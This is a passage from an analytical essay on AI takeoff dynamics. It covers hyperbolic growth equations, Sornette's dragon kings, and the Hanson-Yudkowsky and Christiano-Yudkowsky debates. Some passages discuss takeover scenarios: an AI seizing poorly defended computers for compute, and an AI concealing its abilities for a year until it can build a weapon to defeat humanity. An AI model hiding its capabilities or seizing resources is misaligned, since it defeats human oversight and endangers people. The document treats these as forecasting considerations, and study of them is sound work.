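# Would a smooth but hyperbolic AI takeoff be a foreseeable trend or a dragon king?

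## What are a takeoff, a hyperbolic curve and a dragon king?

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI that has little effect on the pace of progress to AI that is far more capable than people. Some forecasters think AI capability could follow a hyperbolic curve during a takeoff. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. The term "dragon king" comes from the study of extreme events, where the physicist Didier Sornette introduced it to describe an event that is far larger than others of its kind and has a different cause.

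How people could foresee a smooth hyperbolic takeoff depends partly on whether it would be a dragon king or the continuation of a known trend. Forecasters extend a trend from its past data, but for dragon kings Sornette advises looking for signs that an unusual amplifying mechanism is operating.

### Takeoff

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) traces the idea of a takeoff to a 1983 essay in which the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. In a takeoff, people design an AI that can improve its own design, the improved system designs a better one, and each round is faster than the last. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

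Whether Altman was right depends on when one considers takeoff to begin. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, separates timelines from takeoff. Timelines cover the period until AI can do the work of AI researchers, and takeoff is the period from then until superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the subject in much the same way, and its simulations of takeoff vary widely. Some reach superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration dies down and developers need more computing power to get there.

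The words "fast" and "slow" have caused even more confusion than the question of when a takeoff starts. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects about a dozen definitions, which measure different things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. That condition limits how abruptly growth speeds up, but it doesn't specify when either doubling happens.

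"Fast" therefore conflates the shape of the path, its length and its date. A commenter on the blog post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* gives an example of a takeoff that is fast in only one of these senses. Suppose that developers can reach superintelligence just by training larger models, but that the last step takes 10^34 arithmetic operations, which they won't be able to afford for a long time. Suppose also that the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10^33. The two milestones might then be only a year apart. It is clearer to describe this takeoff as continuous, with no jump, short and late than to argue over whether it is fast.

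### Hyperbolic growth

Let x stand for some measure of AI capability, or of anything else that grows. In linear growth x gains the same amount every year. In exponential growth it gains the same percentage every year, so its doubling time never changes. In hyperbolic growth the percentage itself goes up as x goes up. One equation covers all of these:

dx/dt = k·x^(1+β)

The left side is the speed at which x grows. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, k·x^β. The constant k sets the pace, and switching units from years to months changes only k. The acceleration exponent β sets how the growth rate changes as x grows. At β = −1 the speed is constant and growth is linear. At β = 0 the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. Any positive β makes growth hyperbolic. At β = 1, for example, the growth rate doubles whenever x does.

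In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) credits a 1960 article on world population by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot with applying this equation to human history. They preferred it to the exponential because people interact. If two populations each grow by 1% a year and never meet, their total also grows by 1% a year, so exponential growth requires no contact between the parts of a system. But people copy one another's inventions, and a larger population has more inventions to copy, so the growth rate rises with scale. A positive β is the simplest way to express this.

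The solution is easiest to find by following x^(−β) in place of x. Under the equation this quantity falls at the constant speed β·k, in a straight line, and a falling straight line must reach zero. When x^(−β) reaches zero, x is infinite. The date at which this happens is the blow-up date, t_c, and the whole path is

x = x0·(1 − t/t_c)^(−1/β), with t_c = 1/(β·k·x0^β)

where x0 is the level at the start. Since k·x0^β is just the growth rate at the start, and any moment can serve as the start, a simple rule follows: the time left always equals 1/(β × current growth rate).

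If β = 1, the solution is x0/(1 − t/t_c), which reaches 2·x0 halfway to the blow-up date. If the first doubling takes 4 years, t_c is therefore 8 years away. The next doublings take 2 years, 1 year and half a year. Infinitely many doublings fit into the 8 years because 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 8. The rule gives the same result from the growth rate. At the start, x grows at a rate of 12.5% a year, and 1/0.125 is 8. After the first doubling, the rate is 25% and 4 years remain.

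Three quantities that all start at 1 and all grow at that same initial rate diverge as follows:

| Years elapsed | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 6 | 1.75 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 7 | 1.88 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 7.5 | 1.94 | 2.55 | 16 |
| 7.9 | 1.99 | 2.68 | 80 |

After one year, the linear and hyperbolic paths differ by less than 2%, which a noisy measurement would hide. Most of the difference arises in the last eighth of the period. If x were world output, this takeoff would count as slow by Christiano's definition, because a complete four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling.

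Other positive exponents also lead to a blow-up at a finite date, with each doubling taking 2^(−β) times as long as the one before. Roodman's preferred estimate for world output since 10,000 BCE is β = 0.55, at which each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. A first doubling of 4 years would then be followed by doublings of 2.7 and 1.9 years, with a blow-up 12.6 years after the start. A very small exponent only delays the blow-up. With β = 0.1 and initial growth of 12.5% a year, it is 80 years away, compared with 8 years at β = 1. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) gives the general result that a singularity appears at a finite date even if the growth rate rises with only an arbitrarily small positive power of x.

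The curve has no jumps before t_c. It has a definite slope at every moment, and k and β are the same on the flat part as on the steep part. Where a chart of the curve seems to bend depends on the vertical scale, so the bend moves when the chart is redrawn with a different maximum. The infinity at t_c means that the equation stops applying before then and some other process takes over, which is why Johansen and Sornette treat such a singularity as the sign of an approaching change of regime.

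Growth can be faster than exponential without being hyperbolic. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the measure becomes enormous but is finite at every date. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date because its growth rate rises at a speed proportional to the square of that rate. Each time the growth rate doubles, the time left before the blow-up halves. If the rate climbs from 10% to 20% in a month, exactly one more month remains, so the hyperbola's growth rate becomes infinite when the rate in the example reaches 30%.

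The choice of measure also matters less for a hyperbola than for milder accelerations. Nobody has a natural unit of intelligence, so one researcher may report x where another reports its logarithm. Taking logarithms can turn a faster-than-exponential curve into one that grows more slowly than an exponential, but the logarithm of a hyperbola still goes to infinity at the same t_c. A score with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test, cannot go to infinity, whatever the underlying ability does. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds that the choice of measure often affects whether growth counts as super-exponential, but has much less effect on whether it is heading for a singularity.

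A takeoff does not have to be hyperbolic either. The AI Futures Project finds that a rapid takeoff usually needs a feedback loop in which each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the last. METR's simpler model deliberately leaves that loop out, but in most of its simulations AI software still becomes between a thousand and ten million times more efficient by 2035. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that a takeoff is hyperbolic. The case for a hyperbolic takeoff has to rest on shrinking doubling times and a mechanism that would keep them shrinking.

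### Power-law tails, black swans and dragon kings

Dragon kings belong to the statistics of sizes. Human heights cluster around an average, and nobody is ten times as tall as anybody else. City populations do not behave like that. Many countries have a great number of small towns, fewer large ones and a handful of giants, and the numbers thin out in a regular way. Statisticians describe the pattern with a power-law tail, in which the probability of a size x is, for large x,

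P(x) ∝ 1/x^(1+μ)

The number of cases above a given size is then divided by 2^μ each time the size doubles. For cities μ is often close to 1, so about half as many cities exceed two million inhabitants as exceed one million, and about a quarter as many exceed four million. Larger cases keep getting rarer at this steady rate, with no typical largest size.

The usual explanation for city sizes is proportional growth, in which every town grows or shrinks by a random percentage that does not depend on its size. This is the growth equation with β = 0 and randomness added. Under this explanation, a very large city is a small town that happened to grow quickly for a long time.

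Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, describes the pessimistic conclusion that many scientists drew from such patterns. If large events follow the same distribution as small ones, they probably share a cause with them. On this view, a great earthquake is an ordinary earthquake that did not stop, so nothing distinguishes it at the start and no precursor can signal it.

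Sornette groups the black swan with this view. Nassim Taleb, who made the term famous in a 2007 book, gives a black swan three attributes in the *Prologue to The Black Swan*. It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. After it happens, people concoct explanations that make it look predictable. This definition depends on what people could have known beforehand, so black swans fit power laws less closely than Sornette's grouping suggests. Someone who knows the power law for earthquakes expects a great one sooner or later and can estimate how often they occur, though not when the next will come. For that person, a great earthquake is hardly a black swan.

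Sornette proposed the dragon king in contrast to both ideas, and the standard example is Paris. The sizes of French cities follow a power law with an exponent close to 1, except that Paris is several times larger than the law fitted to the other cities predicts. Chance growth can explain the sizes of Lyon and Marseille, but not that of Paris. Sornette's explanation is that French governments centralised the country on Paris for centuries, and the city's importance drew in still more of the nation's life. The word "king" refers to the wealth of royals, some of whose fortunes lie far above the power law that describes their subjects' wealth. "Dragon" adds that such cases differ in kind from the rest, as a dragon does from ordinary animals. Sornette had earlier called them outliers, but dropped the term because statisticians tend to discard outliers as errors, and anyone who wants to understand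 France needs to include Paris.

*Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) defines a dragon king by two properties. It does not belong to the same population as the other events, which in the simplest cases means that it lies beyond the tail of their distribution. It also results from amplifying mechanisms that are "not necessary fully active for the rest of the population". Both properties are required, because a power law has no upper limit and will occasionally produce a giant event by chance, and an unusual mechanism can produce an event that fits among the others. For Paris, the evidence on size is a plot of French cities by rank, in which Paris alone lies far from the line. The evidence on mechanism is historical and weaker, because a historian can find something special about almost any capital after the fact.

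The phrase "fully active" is open to dispute. Other French towns also gained from being seats of administration, though to a lesser degree. The amplifier may therefore act weakly across a population and strongly in one member, and the definition does not specify how large the difference must be. Sornette and Ouillon call the subject "a very delicate and difficult field", partly because there are so few data on extreme events.

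The concept is still attractive because a special mechanism can leave traces while it builds up, which could make the extreme event foreseeable. Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, describes dragon kings as "rare, extreme, but generated by identifiable mechanisms of self-amplification". He compares the forecaster to a doctor, who cannot say which day a patient will fall ill but can recognise the symptoms of a developing disease. Sornette (2026), in *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory*, makes the same claim about wars and political collapses, and adds that simply extrapolating trends is not enough to anticipate them.

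### The puzzle

A hyperbolic takeoff fits both descriptions. Barnett defines a continuous takeoff as one roughly in line with what people would have expected "by extrapolating from past progress". A hyperbola seems to qualify, because it has no break and its two constants stay the same throughout, so anyone who knows them can calculate the rest of the path. But Barnett notes that technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, and someone who extended the eighteenth-century trend without foreseeing the industrial revolution would have been badly wrong.

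In Sornette's theory, dragon kings generally arise from positive feedback. The best-studied ones, such as the rupture of materials and the crashes that follow financial bubbles, come after a period of self-reinforcing growth. Sornette also holds that most crises can result from a smooth change in some underlying condition, without a large outside shock, and that extending past behaviour across such a transition is "fundamentally mistaken". The smoothness of a trend therefore doesn't guarantee that it will continue. To extrapolate a hyperbolic takeoff, a forecaster needs the exponent β, which measures the strength of the same kind of self-amplification that Sornette considers the cause of dragon kings.

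## What did the foom debate disagree about, and does a gradual takeoff finish sooner?

A forecaster can extrapolate a takeoff only if it follows some steady law, and people who study AI have disagreed about that since 2008. Late that year, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began a long argument on the blog Overcoming Bias about "foom", Yudkowsky's word for a very rapid, local takeoff in which one AI system improves itself far beyond all others. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a guide to the exchange, lists a live debate in June 2011, a book of the posts in 2013 and one more post by Hanson in 2014. Paul Christiano later argued against foom on somewhat different grounds, and he debated Yudkowsky in 2021.

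### One system or the whole economy

Yudkowsky's case rests on feedback. Human brains evolved by natural selection but did not redesign it, and the science and technology they produced changed the brain itself very little. In an AI able to rewrite its own code, each improvement would also improve the system making the improvements. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond, which makes returns compound instead of growing linearly. He expected such feedback either to fizzle out, as improvements stopped leading to further improvements, or to produce explosive growth. Steady growth in between would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

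In the growth equation, the border between fizzling and running away is β = 0, since below zero each doubling takes longer than the last. It would be a coincidence if AI that does its own research landed exactly on that border, but this shows only that β is probably not zero. A takeoff with β = 0.1 accelerates so gently that its blow-up could be many decades away. Foom requires either a large exponent or a sudden change, and Yudkowsky expected sudden changes. One of his examples is an AI that takes over poorly defended computers across the internet and gains several orders of magnitude more computing power at once. Because he expected such jumps and bottlenecks, he declined to put numbers on the curve.

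Hanson expected growth to speed up, but he disputed that one system would outgrow everybody else. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* he predicted a break "more dramatic than those brought on by the agricultural and industrial revolutions", in keeping with his view of history as a series of ever faster growth modes. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* quotes him as saying the issue is "the relative rate of growth of one AI system" against the rest of the world. Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, gives the scenario Hanson rejects, in which a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finds one big innovation in AI architecture, and its system quickly pulls away.

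Hanson objects that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, so there is no single thing to improve. He argues that to out-innovate the world, a system would need better versions of thousands of specialised parts, which the rest of the world is also improving and trading. A project that keeps its discoveries secret stops others from building on them but gives up revenue that would help it grow. Hanson compares believers in foom to somebody in the year 1000 who has heard that industry is coming and pictures a lone blacksmith creating it in his workshop.

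Yudkowsky later counted GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could do many unrelated tasks, as a refutation of Hanson. GPT-3 does weaken the idea that general ability needs thousands of separately built parts. It has less bearing on Hanson's main point, which was about whether one project can leave all the others behind.

They also disagreed about what evidence could settle the question. Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the process of improvement matter most, the largest speed-ups in history should coincide with the start of natural selection and of human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. Hanson found little sign of this. The arrival of human culture is barely noticeable beside the main events of the fossil record. The arrivals of humans, farming and industry seem to have raised growth rates by similar factors, although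 Yudkowsky's theory implies that the arrival of humans should have raised them far more than the other two.

Yudkowsky answered that he was describing how quickly a process finds better designs, and that population and output are poor measures of this. For example, a new kind of wolf that burns 10% more energy a day and hunts 20% better may replace the old kind and still leave fewer wolves in the territory, because the supply of prey is fixed. Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky could not connect his abstractions to the historical record, he needed other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky said that he was asking only whether the curves fall within the narrow range that would permit a gentle takeoff, which takes far less data than predicting a growth rate. On this defence, Hanson's figures do not count against the theory, but forecasters also have no trend to extrapolate.

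### Christiano against Yudkowsky

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, made a simpler argument for a continuous takeoff. It is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of any very powerful AI first. That earlier AI would provide almost as much growth and military power, so the most powerful systems would arrive in a world that AI had already radically transformed. Christiano expected continuously accelerating, hyperbolic growth.

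Yudkowsky commented on the essay line by line in September 2021 and then discussed it with Christiano in a chat, published as a transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky accepts that every invention has forerunners, but he denies that a forerunner with 95% of the technology has anything like 95% of the effect, or even 10%. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew at a fifth of the speed. No cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas was handling a tenth of its transactions a year earlier. His favourite example is the chimpanzee, which has nearly all of the human brain's machinery but has not got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

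Christiano replies to the chimpanzee example that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not technology, and that the abilities that make humans powerful were close to a side effect. A process can change smoothly on the measure it is optimising and jump on others. AI developers try to make their systems useful, so usefulness should improve smoothly. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that designs ever better products but forgets to set up a sales department, so its sales leap from nothing to millions when it finally opens one. A company that cared about profit would have set up the department much earlier, and its sales would have grown more gradually.

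This reply seems to weaken the analogy, and Alexander came away thinking that the analogy deserves little weight. But Yudkowsky draws a narrower lesson from the same case. A modest number of genetic changes to an ape produced an animal that could eventually build nuclear plants, so there are designs in which a small change adds a lot of general ability. Developers trying to build useful systems may find lesser designs first, but they won't necessarily have years to profit from those before they find the better one.

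How much time they have depends partly on how thoroughly people are already searching. Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that broke the trend in computer Go. Christiano says it jumped ahead because the field moved from individual programmers to a large, well-funded laboratory. He thinks that where many companies already spend heavily, they have found the easy improvements, so no single team can take a huge step. He says he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if AI research spending went from $100 billion over the field's whole history to $1 trillion in a single year. Yudkowsky thinks large budgets do less to prevent sudden jumps than Christiano suggests, because investors crowd into the directions they already believe in. He thinks the decisive system could be a strange prototype outside those directions, just as the Wright Flyer accounted for a tiny part of all spending on transport.

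Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about self-improvement. Christiano's rule is that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied with the example of nuclear fission, where a tiny, continuous change in a pile of uranium can turn a dying reaction into a growing one. Each neutron in the pile causes, on average, some number of further neutrons, called the multiplication factor. Over 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 shrinks the number of neutrons about 22,000-fold, while a factor of 1.001 multiplies it about 22,000-fold.

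The arithmetic of the example also supports Christiano's view. At a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons takes 693 generations to double. That is quick in a reactor only because a generation lasts a small fraction of a second. If each generation were a month-long cycle of AI research, doubling would take 58 years. Growth feeds on itself once it crosses the threshold, but how abrupt it feels depends on the size of the factor and the length of a cycle. Yudkowsky expects the cycles to become extremely short, with mediocre self-improvement coming perhaps a month, or an hour, before great self-improvement.

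Christiano counters that if human researchers double the quality of AI every year, AI should overtake them as the main source of progress when it can also produce a doubling in about a year. He argues that it makes no sense for AI to contribute nothing until the day it can produce a doubling in ten seconds. If some system can foom in a day, an earlier one could have foomed in a month, and would have done so first. From the crossover, he imagines doublings that take 12 months, then 6, then 3. This is a hyperbola with β = 1, which reaches its blow-up date 24 months after the first of those doublings begins.

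Yudkowsky did not accept the terms of this calculation. He asked at what point in prehistory human intelligence was exactly as fast as evolution, and he doubted that anybody could say what belongs on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress. Christiano proposed the computing power needed for a given task, which falls as methods improve. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be worth measuring but did not think it obviously relevant. If Christiano is right, a forecaster can measure the doubling time at the crossover and estimate how long is left, but on Yudkowsky's view such measurements may follow a smooth trend that has little to do with when takeoff comes.

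### The doubling test

People can check Christiano's forecast because he defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins. If the two periods could overlap, the four years could include the one-year doubling, and every takeoff would count as slow.

Whether a pure hyperbola passes depends only on its exponent. Let s be the number of years left before the blow-up date. Output is proportional to s^(−1/β), so it doubles whenever s shrinks by a factor of 2^β. A doubling that takes n years therefore

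- begins when s = n·2^β/(2^β − 1)
- ends when s = n/(2^β − 1).

The four-year doubling ends with 4/(2^β − 1) years left, and the one-year doubling begins with 2^β/(2^β − 1) years left. The four-year doubling is over in time if 4 ≥ 2^β, which means

β ≤ 2.

At β = 2 each doubling takes a quarter as long as the one before, so a one-year doubling begins as soon as a four-year doubling ends. At β = 3 each takes an eighth as long. The first one-year doubling then begins about 1.14 years before the blow-up, more than half a year before the four-year doubling ends. Christiano's definition makes this a fast takeoff, even though the curve has no jumps. Christiano adds that an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling, which for a hyperbola gives the same limit of β = 2. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for the history of world output is well below that limit.

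A takeoff can also fail the test without any hyperbola. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest. If the AI part starts small and grows steadily but very quickly, it hardly affects total output until shortly before it dominates. Christiano worked out the borderline in a comment on that post. Suppose AI output adds to human output and triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from 2 to 4. In the four years before that, AI grew from about 1% to 100% of human output. With ordinary growth in the human part, total output slightly more than doubled over those four years, so the takeoff passes. If AI output quadruples every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI has reached only half of human output. Total output grew by only about 50% in the previous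 four years, or somewhat more with ordinary growth, so the takeoff fails.

This sum leaves out two effects that Christiano expects to slow a takeoff down. People and AI may be more productive together than apart, and AI research needs computers as well as labour, so doubling the labour alone will not double the research. But AI labour may go disproportionately into AI research. If half of it did, progress could speed up noticeably once AI was doing the work of millions of people, long before it was doing the work of billions.

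When he wrote *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano, the leading defender of continuous takeoffs, gave a fast takeoff a probability of 30%. In the later comment he raised this to between 40% and 50%, but almost all of it now lay on paths close to the borderline. He put scenarios with a real jump, which he and others had compared to the invention of teleportation, below 10%. He had become more confident that there would be no jump even as his odds of a "fast" takeoff rose, so the odds on his doubling test are not odds on continuity.

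The test can also count a takeoff as gradual when it ends with a jump. In a scenario that Yudkowsky sketched but did not think likely, somebody uses a persuasive language model to win voters over to open borders and more housing, and world output doubles in four years. Then somebody builds an AI that fooms. Yudkowsky objects that the test measures the wrong thing, because he thinks everybody dies in this scenario too.

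Yudkowsky expects output to keep growing at about 5% a year, with no warning, until the moment when "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". (Christiano pointed out in the chat that growth was nearer 3% or 4%.) Yudkowsky expects this because he thinks rules and bureaucracy hold back output more than a lack of cleverness does. If AI cuts the time to design a vaccine from a day to an hour, patients gain almost nothing, because approval takes years. An AI that could build houses would run into the laws that already stop people from building them. Only an AI powerful enough to get round governments would escape these limits, and by then it could end the world.

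Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argues that takeoff shouldn't be measured by output, even if Yudkowsky is wrong about foom. Forecasters who worry about AI care most about what he calls the point of no return, the date after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk. Advances in AI would cause both that loss and faster output growth, but the two may depend on different abilities and take different lengths of time to follow, so there is no reason to expect them together. Kokotajlo gives the example of European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and held ports all along the coasts of Africa and Asia, while world output was still roughly on its ancient trend. Output growth didn't speed up much until around 1850. He reports that Christiano was unconvinced and still expected output to accelerate first, partly because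 AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier technologies did.

Price indexes give a further reason for doubt. Suppose AI makes half of a fixed basket of goods, by cost, ten times cheaper and leaves the other half's price unchanged. The basket then costs 55% of what it did, so the same money buys 1.8 times as much. If the first half instead becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the same money buys almost 2 times as much. Output measured this way is therefore only about 10% higher after the far larger advance. The β ≤ 2 result applies to output, and AI capability could follow a curve with quite a different exponent.

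### Does a continuous takeoff finish sooner?

Christiano's essay also argued that AI has a larger impact on the world, and has it sooner, if takeoff is slow. In the 2024 blog post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon weakly expects continuous takeoffs to arrive earlier on average, because AI helps to build better AI throughout, whereas in a sudden takeoff nobody seriously applies AI to AI research until near the end. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes the time savings as small in the early stages, when AI speeds up research a little, and large in the later stages, when AI does most of the research.

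An example shows how this could happen. Suppose that researchers must complete 100 units of research before AI can take over its own development, and that people alone produce 5 units a year. On the sudden path AI gives no help before this threshold, so people reach it after 20 years, and the rest of the takeoff is over almost at once. On the continuous path, let research speed rise in proportion to progress, so that it has doubled by the threshold. After R units the speed is 5·(1 + R/100) units a year, and the total time is

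∫ dR / [5·(1 + R/100)], from R = 0 to 100, = 20·ln 2 ≈ 13.9 years.

AI's help has saved 6.1 years. If the continuous takeoff then takes 3 years to go from the threshold to superintelligence, it finishes after about 17 years, and the sudden one finishes after 20.

This result holds only if both paths require the same amount of research and the final phase is shorter than the time saved. A final phase of 7 years would reverse the order. Weak help from AI would also reverse it. If AI raised research speed by only 20% by the threshold, people would reach the threshold after 18.2 years, and with 3 more years the continuous takeoff would finish second. For it to finish first with a 3-year final phase, AI has to raise the speed by at least about 37%.

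Three years is a reasonable figure to try. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, the researcher Tom Davidson puts the chance that takeoff lasts less than one year at about 25%, less than three years at about 50%, and less than ten years at about 80%. He counts from AI that could do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that could do all of them. If he counts from 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI research and development instead, the chance of less than three years falls to about 30%.

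On a pure hyperbola, however, k and β determine the final phase, so it needs no separate assumption. Suppose research speed itself grows hyperbolically from 5 units a year. The table gives the year in which research reaches 100 units and the year of the blow-up.

| Speed at the threshold, against the start | β | Threshold reached (year) | Blow-up (year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 14.4 | 28.9 |
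| 2 times | 2 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 times | 3 | 15.6 | 17.8 |
| 4 times | 1 | 10.8 | 14.4 |

The last column gives the latest date superintelligence could arrive, since it would come before the blow-up. If β = 1 and research speed has only doubled by the threshold, the continuous path is still far from finished when the sudden one ends in year 20, and its speed doesn't reach ten times the starting level until year 26. A higher β shortens the final phase, and more help from AI before the threshold brings everything forward. A smooth hyperbolic takeoff finishes sooner than a sudden one only if AI contributes a great deal early or β is high. Anyone who predicts both modest early help and a short final phase has to assume either a high β or a change in the growth law near the threshold.

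Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that the comparison assumes both sides can agree on when superintelligence becomes reachable. He says this date "is not a fixed point in time", because it depends on what one believes about how AI ability scales. People who expected slow takeoffs in 2021 usually also expected AI to have its large effects later than Yudkowsky did. On his version of the graph, the slow curve starts to climb a little before the fast one peaks, and it peaks later.

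He is right about the people, and defenders of the claim can accept this, since they are comparing two takeoffs that require equally difficult research. *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* puts this condition in its title. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth of ability.) The post explains that someone can consistently expect a takeoff to be both gradual and late, because each improvement in AI may be hard to make. Its author added the condition after a commenter objected that "all else being equal" was too vague. Two takeoffs differ in many ways, so anyone comparing them has to specify what stays the same: total research effort, only human effort, or how people decide to spend money.

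Another commenter showed that either path could reach AGI first, even if AGI's difficulty is fixed. If both paths would reach AGI in year 20 without AI's help, the continuous path gets there sooner, because it has useful weaker systems before then that speed up the work. But suppose both paths reach a system half as difficult as AGI in year 20. On the sudden path, AGI follows immediately. On the continuous path, AGI would arrive in year 30 without AI's help and in year 25 with it, which is still later than on the sudden path.

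In the calculation where continuous takeoffs finish sooner, the forecaster knows how much research remains, whereas in the other the forecaster knows how good AI is so far. Real forecasters are closer to the second position, since they can test today's systems but don't know how far away the threshold is. For them, learning that takeoff will be sudden could be a reason to expect it earlier, because a threshold might lie just ahead. The claim that continuous takeoffs finish sooner is therefore sound for comparing two paths with the same work left to do, but much weaker for predicting when the actual takeoff will happen.

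The other objections in the comments are weaker. One reader imagined AGI arriving tomorrow through a sudden takeoff, which no gradual takeoff could beat. The reply was that a world one day away from AGI has less research left to do, so the problem is not equally hard in the two cases. Another reader argued that a gradual takeoff gains nothing if investment is saturated, meaning that developers on the sudden path already have all the money and people they can use. Saturation would remove the benefit of extra funding, but AI's own contribution to research would still help unless more labour of any kind was useless.

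Some readers of Raemon's post accepted the claim but objected to the word "faster". One pointed out that someone who leaves Los Angeles by car on Monday may reach New York before someone who flies there on Friday, but nobody would call the drive faster. In the example above, the continuous takeoff finishes earlier, but its final phase takes 3 years, while that of the sudden takeoff takes hardly any time. The continuous takeoff therefore gives people more time to react once AI begins to matter.

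### What observers would see beforehand

According to Alexander, it becomes obvious before a continuous takeoff that something enormous is happening, and there is time to study AI systems slightly below human level and to involve governments. Before a foom, he says, conventional wisdom still holds that transformative AI is thirty years away.

In 2021 Christiano expected AI to become more useful in one field after another, without leaping from useless to superhuman. He guessed that Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant, would quickly reach some value below $10 million a year and then double annually. Closer to takeoff, he expected companies like Google to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, chip production to expand fast enough to raise the price of its inputs, and total investment to reach trillions. Google and its peers might then make up 10% to 20% of the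 American economy. He also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe.

Yudkowsky said that the trillions sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, and that 10% growth clearly due to AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's story. He offered few predictions of his own. He said it wouldn't surprise him much if Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. If the world lasted another ten years, he could imagine self-driving cars, a much better Codex and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI companions. Christiano complained that a theory with "crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand" was hard to test. He was also annoyed that Yudkowsky claimed credit when events such as AlphaGo surprised other people, though Yudkowsky hadn't said in advance what to expect.

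The complaint is fair, and it means that evidence tests the two views unequally. Sudden jumps in the value of AI products would count against Christiano. Years of smooth growth would support him, but would count only weakly against Yudkowsky, who allows for a decisive prototype outside the main line of investment. Yudkowsky also has reasons why progress that is smooth underneath might not look smooth. Alexander illustrates one with an AI whose IQ triples every year but which people can measure only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, researchers report a small gain on some benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society, although the rate of progress has not changed. Another reason is that an AI might conceal its abilities. Suppose an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would defeat humanity. Its best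 plan is to appear harmless for a year, and during that year the trend that people observe would flatten.

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to agree on a bet but ended the conversation without one. Part of the difficulty was that Yudkowsky could win only at the end of the world, although he thought that in some scenarios events might prove him right about six months earlier. Christiano asked whether the curves relating a model's errors to its size would look different as AI approached what Yudkowsky calls the "real core of generality". Yudkowsky answered that the decisive technology might cause no big jump on existing tasks and could begin by improving much faster on tasks that few people were working on at the time.

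## Can an event that builds up smoothly be a dragon king?

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about whether a takeoff would contain a sudden jump, but under Sornette's theory an event can be a dragon king without one. Several standard examples build up through continuous, self-reinforcing growth. Li, Sornette and colleagues write in *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024) that unchecked positive feedback generally leads to the same kind of blow-up as a hyperbola. It is less clear which part of such a process is the dragon king, because in some examples it is the growth itself and in others it is the event that ends the growth.

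### Breaking materials

Li and colleagues illustrate the feedback with a bar under a constant pulling force F. Let A be the cross-section of the bar. The stress on the material is F/A, and damage eats the bar away at a speed that depends on the stress:

dA/dt = −(F/A)^n

where n is a positive number. As the bar gets thinner, the stress on what remains goes up, so it thins faster still. The solution is

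A ∝ (t_c − t)^(1/(n+1))

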